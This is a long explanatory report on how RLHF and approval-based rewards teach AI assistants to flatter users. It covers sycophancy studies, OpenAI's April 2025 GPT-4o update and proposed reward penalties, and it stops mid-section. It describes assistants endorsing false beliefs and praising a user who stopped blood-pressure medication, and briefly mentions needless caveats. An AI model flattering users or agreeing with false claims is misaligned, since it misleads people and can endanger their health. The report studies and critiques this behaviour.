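# Training AI assistants for correctness in the situation instead of user approval

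## What assistants are trained to maximise, and what would replace it

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model, a program that reads text and continues it a few characters at a time. Developers first train the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the web. They then train it to give good replies, and for this they have relied heavily on human opinion. People compare replies and pick the one they like better, and training pushes the model towards replies like the ones they picked.

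People sometimes prefer agreement to a right answer, so a model trained on their choices can learn sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear when accuracy or sound judgement calls for something else. Researchers and companies have therefore tried training models to give answers that are correct for the facts, the purpose, the stakes and the person asking, whether or not they please. "Correctness for the situation" is this report's working name for that target, not an established technical term.

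### From text prediction to a trained assistant

Text prediction alone does not produce an assistant. A model trained only to predict text may follow a question with an answer or with several similar questions, because web pages contain both. OpenAI's remedy became the standard one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps that turned the company's GPT-3 model into InstructGPT.

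A team of about 40 contractors first wrote the kind of replies OpenAI wanted, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts (a prompt is whatever the user types). Contractors then ranked between four and nine replies to each of about 33,000 prompts; ranking nine replies produces 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, a second language model that outputs a single number, to predict which reply a contractor would choose. The last step was reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts, with no person involved. The assistant wrote a reply, the reward model gave it a score, called the reward signal, and an algorithm adjusted the assistant to make high-scoring replies more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

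Suppose a user writes: "I feel fine, so I stopped my blood-pressure tablets. Good decision?" The assistant might produce any of these replies:

- Praise: "Good for you for listening to your body. If you feel fine, you made the right call."
- A blunt correction: "No. That was a mistake. Start taking them again."
- An explained correction: "Probably not, unless your doctor agreed to it. High blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, so feeling fine doesn't tell you it is under control, and it can lead to a stroke or a heart attack. What did your doctor say about stopping? If you haven't talked about it, call them today."

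Raters will not all choose alike, and the reward model needs a rule for turning split choices into numbers. The usual one comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. The chance that people prefer reply A to reply B depends only on how far A's reward exceeds B's. In symbols, with r for reward:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be chosen. A response whose reward is higher by 1 is chosen about 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 2 about 88%. Training the reward model means finding the rewards that make the contractors' recorded choices most probable. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) describes r as the "latent true reward function representing human preferences", where "true" means true to what people choose. If six raters in ten pick the praise over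 the blunt correction, the praise has the higher reward by definition, regardless of the effect on the user's health.

A second formula governs the reinforcement learning. The reward model is an approximation, learnt from a limited set of replies, and an assistant that strays far from such replies can hit on text that scores well and reads badly. So developers subtract a penalty for distance from the starting model:

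maximise: average r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y the reply, π the assistant in training and π_ref the model before reinforcement learning. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models differ in the probabilities they assign to possible replies. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that a larger β keeps the assistant closer to π_ref, which leaves it less free to increase its reward.

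*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the exact solution to this objective. In the ideal trained model, each reply's probability is its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. If, for illustration, β is 0.1 and the starting model writes the praise and the blunt correction equally often, the six-in-ten majority for praise becomes odds of about 58 to 1. Real training runs do not match the ideal exactly, and theorists have since worked out when this step amplifies agreement in particular, but a mild majority among raters can become a near-uniform habit in the assistant. Neither formula has a term for truth, so truth counts only to the extent that raters notice it and prefer it.

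Training recipes have grown since 2022. Lambert describes a fully open one, Tülu 3, which used about a million example answers and a million preference pairs, then about 10,000 prompts with ground truth, a known right answer that a program can check the reply against. Training for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, centred on checkable problems but still used preference-based reward models at the end for general requests. Checkable rewards suit mathematics and code, but there is no answer key for a case like the user with the tablets.

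### Why developers chose approval

Assistants have been trained on two kinds of approval. Rater preference is which of two replies a person chooses when a developer asks them to compare the two. User approval is how much the person using the assistant likes a reply at the time, as shown, for example, by a thumbs-up. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on rater preference, and Ouyang and colleagues conceded that a contractor reading someone else's prompt could misjudge what its writer wanted. In April 2025, OpenAI added user approval directly to ChatGPT's reward signal in an update it soon withdrew.

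Ranking replies takes less effort than writing one, and once a reward model is trained, it can score new replies without human help. Both methods can also be used on any topic, while no set of tests with answer keys covers them all. When Ouyang and colleagues sorted their customers' prompts, open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%, while classification and question answering, which automatic scoring handles best, made up about 18%. They also trained a version of GPT-3 on FLAN, a collection of standard language tasks, and contractors preferred InstructGPT's replies to that model's 78% of the time. Comparisons can also capture qualities that most people recognise but would struggle to define, such as the clarity of an explanation of a diagnosis or the kindness of a letter.

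The method also worked, and a training target that ignores approval has to improve on its results. Contractors preferred the replies of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. On tasks where the reply should stick to a supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

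Still, the training target already differed from OpenAI's goal. During training, the contractors put helpfulness first when it conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness. For the final evaluations, OpenAI told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". The training signal was also noisy, as two contractors agreed about 73% of the time.

### When people pick the agreeable answer

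The idea that human preferences taught models to be sycophantic was largely conjecture until Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined the data in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. The group, mostly at Anthropic, first tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and found that all five were sycophantic. When the testers responded with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Meta's Llama 2.

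The researchers then took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's own rater data and had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more empathetic. They used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature influenced the raters. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors of which reply raters preferred. The effects were modest, with no single feature changing a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6%. Raters also favoured truthful replies.

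Another experiment by Sharma and colleagues resembles the case of the tablets. They collected 266 misconceptions and imagined a user stating each one and asking for comment. For each, they prepared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a reply that agreed convincingly. They chose the agreeable reply by generating 4,096 drafts and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored agreement above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above agreement, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored agreement higher 45% of the time. Human crowd-workers, with no internet access, mostly picked the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They could not always tell which reply was right, and wounded pride cannot explain their errors because they did not hold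 the misconceptions themselves.

The study also gives a rough idea of how much a better standard might help. The researchers instructed a model to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 replies to each of the hardest misconceptions, and used a scorer to select one. About 75% of the replies selected by Claude 2's reward model were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% of those selected by an idealised scorer that always favoured truth. However, Claude 2 was already sycophantic before its reinforcement learning started, and only some forms of sycophancy increased during it, so RLHF was not the only cause.

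Newer evidence suggests that the preference-data explanation is narrower than it looked. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), counted agreement as sycophancy only when it was agreement with something that called for correction, qualification or resistance. Across three sets of human comparisons, people preferred the more agreeable reply slightly more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where real users vote between models, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, whose raters come from five countries. The margin was often largest where agreement was appropriate. But for invalid claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The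 preference for agreement seems to depend heavily on whom developers ask and what they ask them to judge. The study did not train a model on these comparisons, so it does not show how much training would amplify a small preference.

Accuracy may please users less than it pleases paid raters. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini four different sets of instructions, ranging from putting accuracy first to agreeing almost no matter what. After repeated pushback on factual questions, the accuracy-first version got 81.9% correct, compared with 59.6% for the version without special instructions and 8.7% for the most agreeable version. Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions with one of the four versions. They rated the accuracy-first version lowest for satisfaction and for respect, where it scored 3.66 out of 5 against 4.47 for the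 most agreeable version. Extra flattery did not detectably improve ratings over the version without special instructions, which was already quite agreeable. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval on different tasks. Their instructions also changed the tone along with the amount of agreement, so participants may have disliked the cold manner more than the disagreement, and the manner would be easier to fix.

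### Four parts of a correct answer

A replacement for approval needs to be defined without reference to whether users like the response. A response is correct for the situation when its content is true, its confidence matches the evidence, it fits the user's purpose and stakes, and it is delivered honestly.

The praise is unjustified because "I feel fine" is poor evidence that stopping was safe. High blood pressure usually causes no symptoms until it has caused serious problems, such as stroke, heart attack or chronic kidney disease, according to *High Blood Pressure*, a patient guide from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute.

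The blunt correction is closer to the truth but too confident. "Start taking them again" is a medical instruction that depends on which drug the user took, how long ago they stopped, and whether a doctor had agreed to the change, and the assistant knows none of these. In the explained correction, the assistant says "probably not, unless", which is about as much as the user's message supports, and asks for the missing fact. Its urgency also fits the stakes, since an unnecessary call to the doctor takes a few minutes and a missed warning could do far more harm. The same urgency about a vitamin pill would be out of place. An honest correction can be warm, but it can't bury the disagreement under compliments or exaggerate the danger to frighten the user into complying.

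So the explained correction ranks first for correctness, the blunt correction second and the praise last. A user who was hoping for a yes may well rank the praise first. A hired rater would probably choose the explained correction but might then rank the praise above the blunt correction, if the pattern Sharma and colleagues found with misconceptions also holds for medicines. Ranking those two in the wrong order matters because reinforcement learning can only score replies that the assistant writes. If the assistant mostly writes praise and blunt corrections, such a rater's preferences will train it to praise.

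### Three questions to put to every case

Somebody has to decide what counts as a right answer about the tablets. The standard might be a known fact, criteria that doctors have written, the user's blood pressure six months later, or a company's published account of how its assistant should behave. These standards have different kinds of authority, and none covers everything people ask.

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each of many thousands of replies, quickly and at low cost, and a panel of cardiologists cannot supply that. Developers usually use a grader, a person or model that scores each reply against the standard, and often give it a rubric, a list of written criteria for the particular request. The assistant then learns from how the grader applies the rubric, which may differ from what the cardiologists had in mind.

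A written scoring standard can reward approval-seeking even when it is meant to promote good values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus write rubrics for 20 attractive values, such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy in the request. The rubric for social harmony gave credit to replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained copies of a small Llama model on these rubrics and other copies on rubrics for the opposite values. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained on the attractive values agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test messages, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposite values. The gap is small, and the researchers had picked the values to bring it out. But an AI judge supplied all the scores, so the models could drift towards flattery without any human rater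 preferring it.

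## The ChatGPT update of April 2025 that rewarded thumbs-up

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

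On 2 May, OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes how the company trained and tested the update and why it went ahead with it. OpenAI was explaining its own mistake within a week of making it, and called its view of the cause an "early assessment".

### Several reward signals in one score

InstructGPT learnt from a single reward model, but by 2025 OpenAI was combining reward signals from several sources. In choosing them, it considered whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, whether they followed its Model Spec (the public document on how its models should behave), and whether users liked them. Some of these criteria were much closer than user approval to correctness in the situation.

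The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier chats) and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The feedback change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believed the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

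A signal can lose influence without anyone deciding to turn it down. Suppose, as the simplest possibility, that training uses a weighted average of a main signal and a thumbs signal:

total reward = (1 − w) × main signal + w × thumbs signal

Here w is the share given to thumbs. Take two of the replies to the user who stopped their blood-pressure tablets, with scores invented for illustration:

| Reply | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Total when w = 0.1 | Total when w = 0.3 |
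|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained correction | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Praise | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

The training favours the correction at a weight of 0.1 and the praise at 0.3. The main signal always scores the correction slightly higher, but users prefer the praise by a much larger margin, so their thumbs ratings decide the outcome once their weight passes 0.2. OpenAI has not published its real weights, and its method of combining signals may be more complicated than an average.

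It also did not say what the primary signal measured. If that signal came largely from a reward model trained on rater preference, the update moved weight from hired raters' approval to users' approval. The two can differ a good deal, since users are often rating replies that judge their own beliefs or decisions.

It is also uncertain how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data contributed to the problem. In its 29 April statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it already used this data to teach its models, and blamed the update's problems on too much attention to short-term feedback. Three days later, it described the data as an additional signal introduced by the update. These accounts can both be true if the company had previously used the data in some other way, but it did not explain. It said that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, and that memory sometimes made sycophancy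 worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI would have had to retrain the model with one change removed at a time to measure how much each change contributed, and it reported no such experiment.

### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI checked the finished model in several ways. Offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts before any customer sees it, covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch tracked sycophancy.

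OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. The users who received the new model seemed to like it.

That result was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up and then counted thumbs-up to see whether the training had worked. The count would rise whether the replies had become more useful or more flattering. For example, a user told they were right to stop taking their tablets may give a thumbs-up in training and again in the test. If they had a stroke two years later, neither dataset would record it.

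The experienced staff at OpenAI who talk to each new model came closest to catching the problem. Some of them reported that this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while but had not asked these testers to look for it specifically, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the assistant, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

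OpenAI had to choose between favourable test results and an unease that its testers could not explain precisely. It launched the update and later called this "the wrong call". The offline tests did not measure sycophancy and the live test rewarded it, so their results had no bearing on the testers' worry. The decision was still understandable at the time, because the offline and live results agreed and a developer that stopped for every vague misgiving would release very little.

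### What OpenAI changed

The company announced several changes to the way it approves new models:

- It would treat problems of behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was hard to quantify and the A/B results were good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to the checks before launch.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.
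- It would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations. It had not drawn attention to the April update because it expected the effect to be small.

OpenAI did not undertake to stop training on thumbs. It still considered the signal useful, because "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong".

OpenAI also promised better tests of whether models follow the Model Spec, which already discouraged sycophancy when the update went out. *OpenAI is rethinking how AI models handle controversial topics*, a news report on the February 2025 edition, described a requirement to give the same facts however a user phrases the question, and to give honest feedback instead of empty praise. Writing this down evidently wasn't enough to prevent sycophancy. When OpenAI (2025) published the 11 April 2025 edition, two weeks before the update, it admitted that its models did "not yet fully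 reflect" the document.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes truthfulness, tone and avoiding sycophancy as defaults, which users or developers can change. A model may adjust its tone based on hints in the conversation, such as by replying casually to a casual user, but only an explicit instruction should change its commitment to truthfulness. In the Spec, OpenAI also commits to optimising responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time spent in the app that doesn't benefit them.

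OpenAI now tests its models against the whole Model Spec, using a method that its researchers Guo and Wolfe describe in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026). They used 596 short conversations, each with a brief rubric, and had GPT-5 Thinking grade every reply from 1 to 7, counting a 6 or a 7 as compliant. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, the lowest of six models, compared with 82% for GPT-5 Instant and 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. Part of the gap exists because the Spec changed after OpenAI trained the older models. The scores cover everything from following instructions to handling dangerous requests, so they are a weak measure of flattery, which OpenAI tests separately.

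OpenAI rewrote the Spec in October 2026. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, under the new version, the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear and should approach questions objectively unless a user asks it to take a side. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a passage close to the idea of correctness for the situation. According to this passage, a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people in the cases they did not foresee, while one that privately decides what they "really" want risks paternalism. The model should therefore consider how the user might respond to relevant information or overlooked consequences, raise these, and leave the decision to the user. The correction about the tablets, with its explanation, does roughly this.

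Mowshowitz thinks the new edition of the Spec is much like the old one. His main complaint is that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so neither the model nor the reader learns from them what to do in a hard case. OpenAI still says, in the same words it used before the April update, that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users objected so strongly that the company brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). The version they wanted back did not include the April update, which had been gone for months, but The Decoder still describes GPT-4o as known for a people-pleasing style.

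Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, analysed nearly 1,500 posts on X from the week the model went offline. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o Model* reports that over 33% of them described the model as more than a tool and 22% as a companion. People who post about losing a chatbot are not typical of the hundreds of millions who use one, but their posts give an idea of what the protesters felt they had lost.

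Some of the reasons subscribers gave for wanting to keep GPT-4o had little to do with flattery. When OpenAI (2026) announced the model's final retirement, it wrote that they had asked for more time to move work such as brainstorming to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. Their feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which came with personality changes and with settings for warmth and enthusiasm. The company has had trouble settling on the right tone. According to its *Model Release Notes*, it made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational on 22 January 2026 and "more measured and grounded" on 10 February.

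OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT three days later. It reported that only 0.1% of users were still choosing the model each day. That figure probably understates users' attachment, because it may count free users, who could not select the model. More than 21,000 people signed a petition to save it (Small, 2026, *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model*), and some began building their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). Developers could still use the base model through OpenAI's API, which lets other software use its models.

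The paying customers who complained in August put commercial pressure on OpenAI, which kept GPT-4o running for them for another six months. When it announced the final retirement, some threatened to cancel their subscriptions and wrote to investors such as Microsoft and SoftBank, Free Press Journal reported. Some may not have followed through, so the protest doesn't show how much money a less agreeable assistant would lose. But a company can expect organised resistance when it removes a model people like, even if the replacement follows its own rules more closely, as GPT-5 did in Guo and Wolfe's tests. An agreeable model can also be expensive. By the time OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it faced several wrongful-death lawsuits that specifically mentioned the model, Small noted.

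### What user feedback is good for

User feedback helped cause the April failure and also helped expose it. OpenAI recognised the problem after two days of watching early use and internal signals, including what users reported. Offline tests had missed it, and no panel of hired raters could have tried the model on as many real tasks in a weekend as users did.

User feedback also identifies faults that are hard to test for. In March 2026 OpenAI reduced needless caveats and conversational dead ends in GPT-5.3 Instant in response to complaints about tone and relevance. OpenAI acknowledged in its release notes that these problems "don't always show up in benchmarks". They are failures of correctness as well as irritations. A reply that hedges a well-established fact misstates how certain the claim is, as does one that overstates a guess. A lecture on nutrition doesn't serve the purpose of a user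 who wanted a dinner recipe, and only the user knows for certain what that purpose was.

A thumbs-down is hard to interpret because it doesn't come with a reason. It might mean that a caveat was pointless, or that it was necessary but unwelcome. User preferences can also conflict with quality for reasons unrelated to flattery. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time its GPT-5.2 Thinking model spent reasoning at the standard and light settings because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. Faster responses help someone with a simple question, but a user with a hard one may not notice that the quicker answer is worse.

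So it matters how a developer uses approval as well as how much weight it gives it. The developer could send disliked replies to a grader, who would check whether the user had objected to an error or to something true, instead of feeding the ratings directly into the reward signal. That is slower than counting clicks, and it would still miss the replies that did the most damage in April, because people seldom complain about an answer that pleases them.

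## Keeping human ratings but penalising agreement with false beliefs

A developer can reduce flattery and still use human ratings. The smallest change is to leave the raters, their comparisons and the reward model alone, and subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the assistant agrees with a user who is wrong. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derived the conditions under which ordinary training makes a model more agreeable, and used them to work out how large the penalty has to be.

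They use a narrower definition of sycophancy than the usual one. Each prompt conveys a belief, which the user may state outright or imply through the wording of a question. Sycophancy is the share of replies that endorse that belief when it is false. This excludes lavish praise for a bad poem and mistakes the model would have made without any hint from the user.

### When training makes a model agree more

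In the ideal version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each reply by an exponential of its reward. Shapira and colleagues prove that training therefore increases a behaviour exactly when, among the starting model's own replies, the behaviour goes with a higher exponentiated reward. In symbols:

change in behaviour = Cov(behaviour, e^(k × reward)) / average of e^(k × reward)

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. The pressure parameter k controls how far training on the reward can move the model from its starting point, and equals one divided by the β of the earlier RLHF formula. Agreement will rise even if nobody rewards it on purpose, provided that agreeing replies also tend to be warm and fluent and raters like warmth and fluency.

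Because a reply either agrees or doesn't, the theorem reduces to a rule about odds:

new odds of agreement = old odds × (average e^(k × reward) of agreeing replies / average e^(k × reward) of correcting replies)

Suppose the starting model agrees with a certain false belief 40% of the time. Every agreeing reply earns a reward of 1.0, every correction earns 0.5, and k is 2. Training weights agreement by e² and correction by e¹, so it multiplies the odds of agreement by e, about 2.72, raising them from 0.67 to 1.81. The trained model then agrees about 64% of the time. If k were 10, it would agree 99% of the time.

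The starting rate matters as well. With k at 2, a model that agreed only 2% of the time would end at about 5%, because training has few agreeing replies to reinforce. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes something similar in Qwen3-8B, a small open model that researchers deliberately rewarded for sycophancy. The model had resisted users' false claims in a spot check before training, and its behaviour was shifting only slowly after 750 training steps.

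In practice, rewards vary among agreeing replies and among corrections. When the pressure is low, only the averages matter, and agreement rises if agreeing replies earn more on average than corrections do. Shapira and colleagues call this difference the mean reward gap. When the pressure is high, a few replies with exceptional scores can outweigh the rest. For example, if agreement always earns 1, while nine corrections in ten earn 0 and the tenth earns 3, corrections average only 0.3, so low-pressure training increases agreement. With k at 2, the rare excellent corrections outweigh the others and training reduces agreement. Similarly, a few very flattering replies with exceptional scores can make high-pressure training increase agreement even when corrections earn more on average. A developer who checks only the averages may therefore predict the wrong direction for high-pressure training.

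### How raters create the gap

The gap comes only from the raters' comparisons in which one reply agrees with the user and the other corrects the user. When both replies agree or both correct, the rater's choice can't be used to measure a preference for agreement.

For each mixed pair, Shapira and colleagues calculate the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing reply, which are zero for an even split and positive when raters choose that reply more often. They prove that the average of these log-odds over the pairs equals the mean reward gap, given unlimited data and choices that fit the Bradley–Terry formula. The gap of 0.5 in the example would arise if raters chose the agreeing reply 62% of the time. If their choices fit the formula imperfectly, a large enough bias still produces a gap in the same direction.

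Agreeing replies can get a lower average reward than corrections even when raters choose agreement more than half the time, because log-odds give great weight to lopsided results. Suppose raters choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine mixed pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the agreeing reply is absurd. They choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but the agreeing replies get a slightly lower average reward than the corrections.

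Balancing the political or scientific views in the data won't remove the bias either. Raters who favour answers that agree with the user will reward opposite answers for users with opposite views, and the reward model can learn to reward agreement itself.

When users in Chatbot Arena made valid factual claims, voters preferred the more agreeable reply by 14.2 percentage points, according to Bhattacharjee and colleagues. They suggest that a model trained on data full of valid claims could learn to associate agreement with reward in general, even though raters had good reason to prefer agreement in those cases. They did not train a model to test this, and the theorems don't cover the possibility because they assume unlimited data.

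Shapira and colleagues offer two explanations for why raters might prefer agreement with a false belief. The agreeing reply may feel more supportive, even to a rater who doesn't share the belief, or the rater may hold the same misconception. A shared misconception is most likely when the rater wrote the prompt, as is always the case with a thumbs-up in ChatGPT. Someone who has stopped taking their blood-pressure tablets because they feel fine presumably thinks that was reasonable, while a stranger reading the message may not. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that feedback is more biased towards agreement when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers.

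They didn't test the conjecture, and the data from Bhattacharjee and colleagues support it only in part. Chatbot Arena's voters, who rate answers to their own prompts, strongly preferred replies that agreed with invalid claims about morals or relationships. The crowd-workers behind Anthropic's data, who were told to choose as if they had written the request, preferred such replies by only 3.4 points. But when users made invalid claims and invited criticism, Chatbot Arena's voters preferred the less agreeable reply by 3.5 points, while Anthropic's crowd-workers preferred the more agreeable one by 6.7. People who ask for criticism of their own claims may be willing to reward it.

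These datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions. A fair test would have authors and strangers rate the same replies. Even if the conjecture held, replacing authors with strangers would have a drawback, because the author knows best what the request was for.

### The smallest penalty that stops the increase

The proposed correction changes the reward only on prompts where the user's belief is false:

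corrected reward = reward − λ × agreement

Agreement is 1 if the reply endorses the belief and 0 otherwise. The penalty, λ, is the logarithm of the ratio that multiplies the odds, divided by k, or zero if the result is negative. In the example, the logarithm of the ratio e¹ is 1 and k is 2, so the penalty is 0.5. An agreeing reply now gets a reward of 0.5, the same as a correction, so training no longer favours either and agreement stays at 40%. Where the reward already favours correction, the penalty is zero and training reduces agreement as it would without the penalty.

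Among all models that agree with the false belief no more often than the starting model, this penalty produces the one closest to the result of ordinary RLHF, as measured by KL divergence. It lowers the reward for every agreeing reply by the same amount, so it doesn't change how the raters' preferences rank agreeing replies against each other, or corrections against each other. If raters prefer an explained correction about the tablets to a blunt one, the assistant still learns to explain.

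However, the penalty only keeps agreement from rising above the original 40%, and a starting model may already be sycophantic, as Claude 2 was before its reinforcement learning. Raising the penalty to 1.0 in the example would reduce agreement to about 20%, but the theorem doesn't determine where to stop. The developer would have to decide how far to override the raters to remove the remaining agreement.

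Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would also be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues derive a version with one penalty for all false beliefs. This version only prevents average agreement with false beliefs from increasing, so agreement could still rise on medical questions if it fell enough on film trivia.

An average also applies only to the kind of prompts used to calculate it, and product features can change those prompts. For example, many assistants now add a profile of the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the synthetic user directly before the question, and inappropriate agreement rose by 7.0 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had no clear effect. Length did not explain the result, since a long conversation about mathematics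 and science slightly reduced agreement, while a long personal conversation increased it. A developer who set the penalty using prompts without profiles would have to recheck it before adding them.

### Evidence from selection and from training

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' test set. The user suggests a wrong answer in some prompts and challenges the assistant's answer in others. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to correct the user, then scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human comparisons.

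The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The figure was similar for reward models with 0.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, so using a larger reward model did not help within that range. The correcting replies had the higher average reward on most prompts, so ordinary training should already make a model less sycophantic on those.

They then tested whether the gap predicted behaviour using best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N replies and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. A larger N selects more strongly for high reward without changing the model. As N grew, the selected replies agreed more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less often on the other prompts. In a separate comparison, a model agreed more after reinforcement learning than before it.

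The 30 to 40% figure is less certain than the direction of these changes. The instructions to agree or correct may have changed the style of the replies as well as their content, and the researchers did not control for length or emotional tone. Some of the measured gap could reflect a preference for confident, encouraging prose.

Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. As evidence that subtracting such a penalty works, they cite *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024). Papadatos and Freedman trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on about 400 examples to recognise sycophancy from a reward model's internal activity. They then subtracted the probe's score from the reward.

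They tested this on feedback about 300 poems. The user either "really" liked or "really" disliked the poem, and GPT-4 judged how much the assistant's feedback shifted to match. The assistant wrote up to 32 comments for each poem, and the reward model selected one. Selecting from more comments made the feedback follow the user's opinion more closely with the ordinary reward, but less closely when they subtracted the probe's score.

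This is encouraging, but the test differed considerably from the 2026 proposal. A poem has no correct answer, so the test measured whether the tone followed the user's taste, not whether the assistant endorsed a false belief. It also involved only selection, not training, and Papadatos and Freedman left the trade-off with performance to later research. In a smaller experiment, they tried Starling, a reward model trained entirely on AI-generated comparisons, and selecting by its ordinary reward reduced sycophancy without any penalty. That fits the theorem, under which whether sycophancy rises or falls depends on what the reward favours. They suggested that Starling might have avoided human bias, or might have been too small to learn to favour sycophancy.

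*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a more recent experiment that did involve training. It used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains an assistant on the comparisons themselves without a separate reward model. Neither penalising individual answers nor filtering the data helped. Very few of the training examples looked sycophantic on their own, so the model had probably learned sycophancy from the data as a whole.

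The researchers succeeded by penalising the model's reliance on an internal "direction", a pattern of activity associated with sycophancy. Sycophancy stopped increasing and the model kept the benefits of preference training, the combination Shapira and colleagues wanted. The answer penalty's failure makes it more important to test Shapira and colleagues' version directly, but doesn't rule it out, because DPO usually learns from a fixed set of answers, while RLHF scores new ones as the model changes.

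### Attractive values that reward agreement

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found in their rubric experiment that the values a scoring standard promotes can also create pressure to agree. They chose the 20 values from a catalogue of 3,602 found in real conversations with AI.

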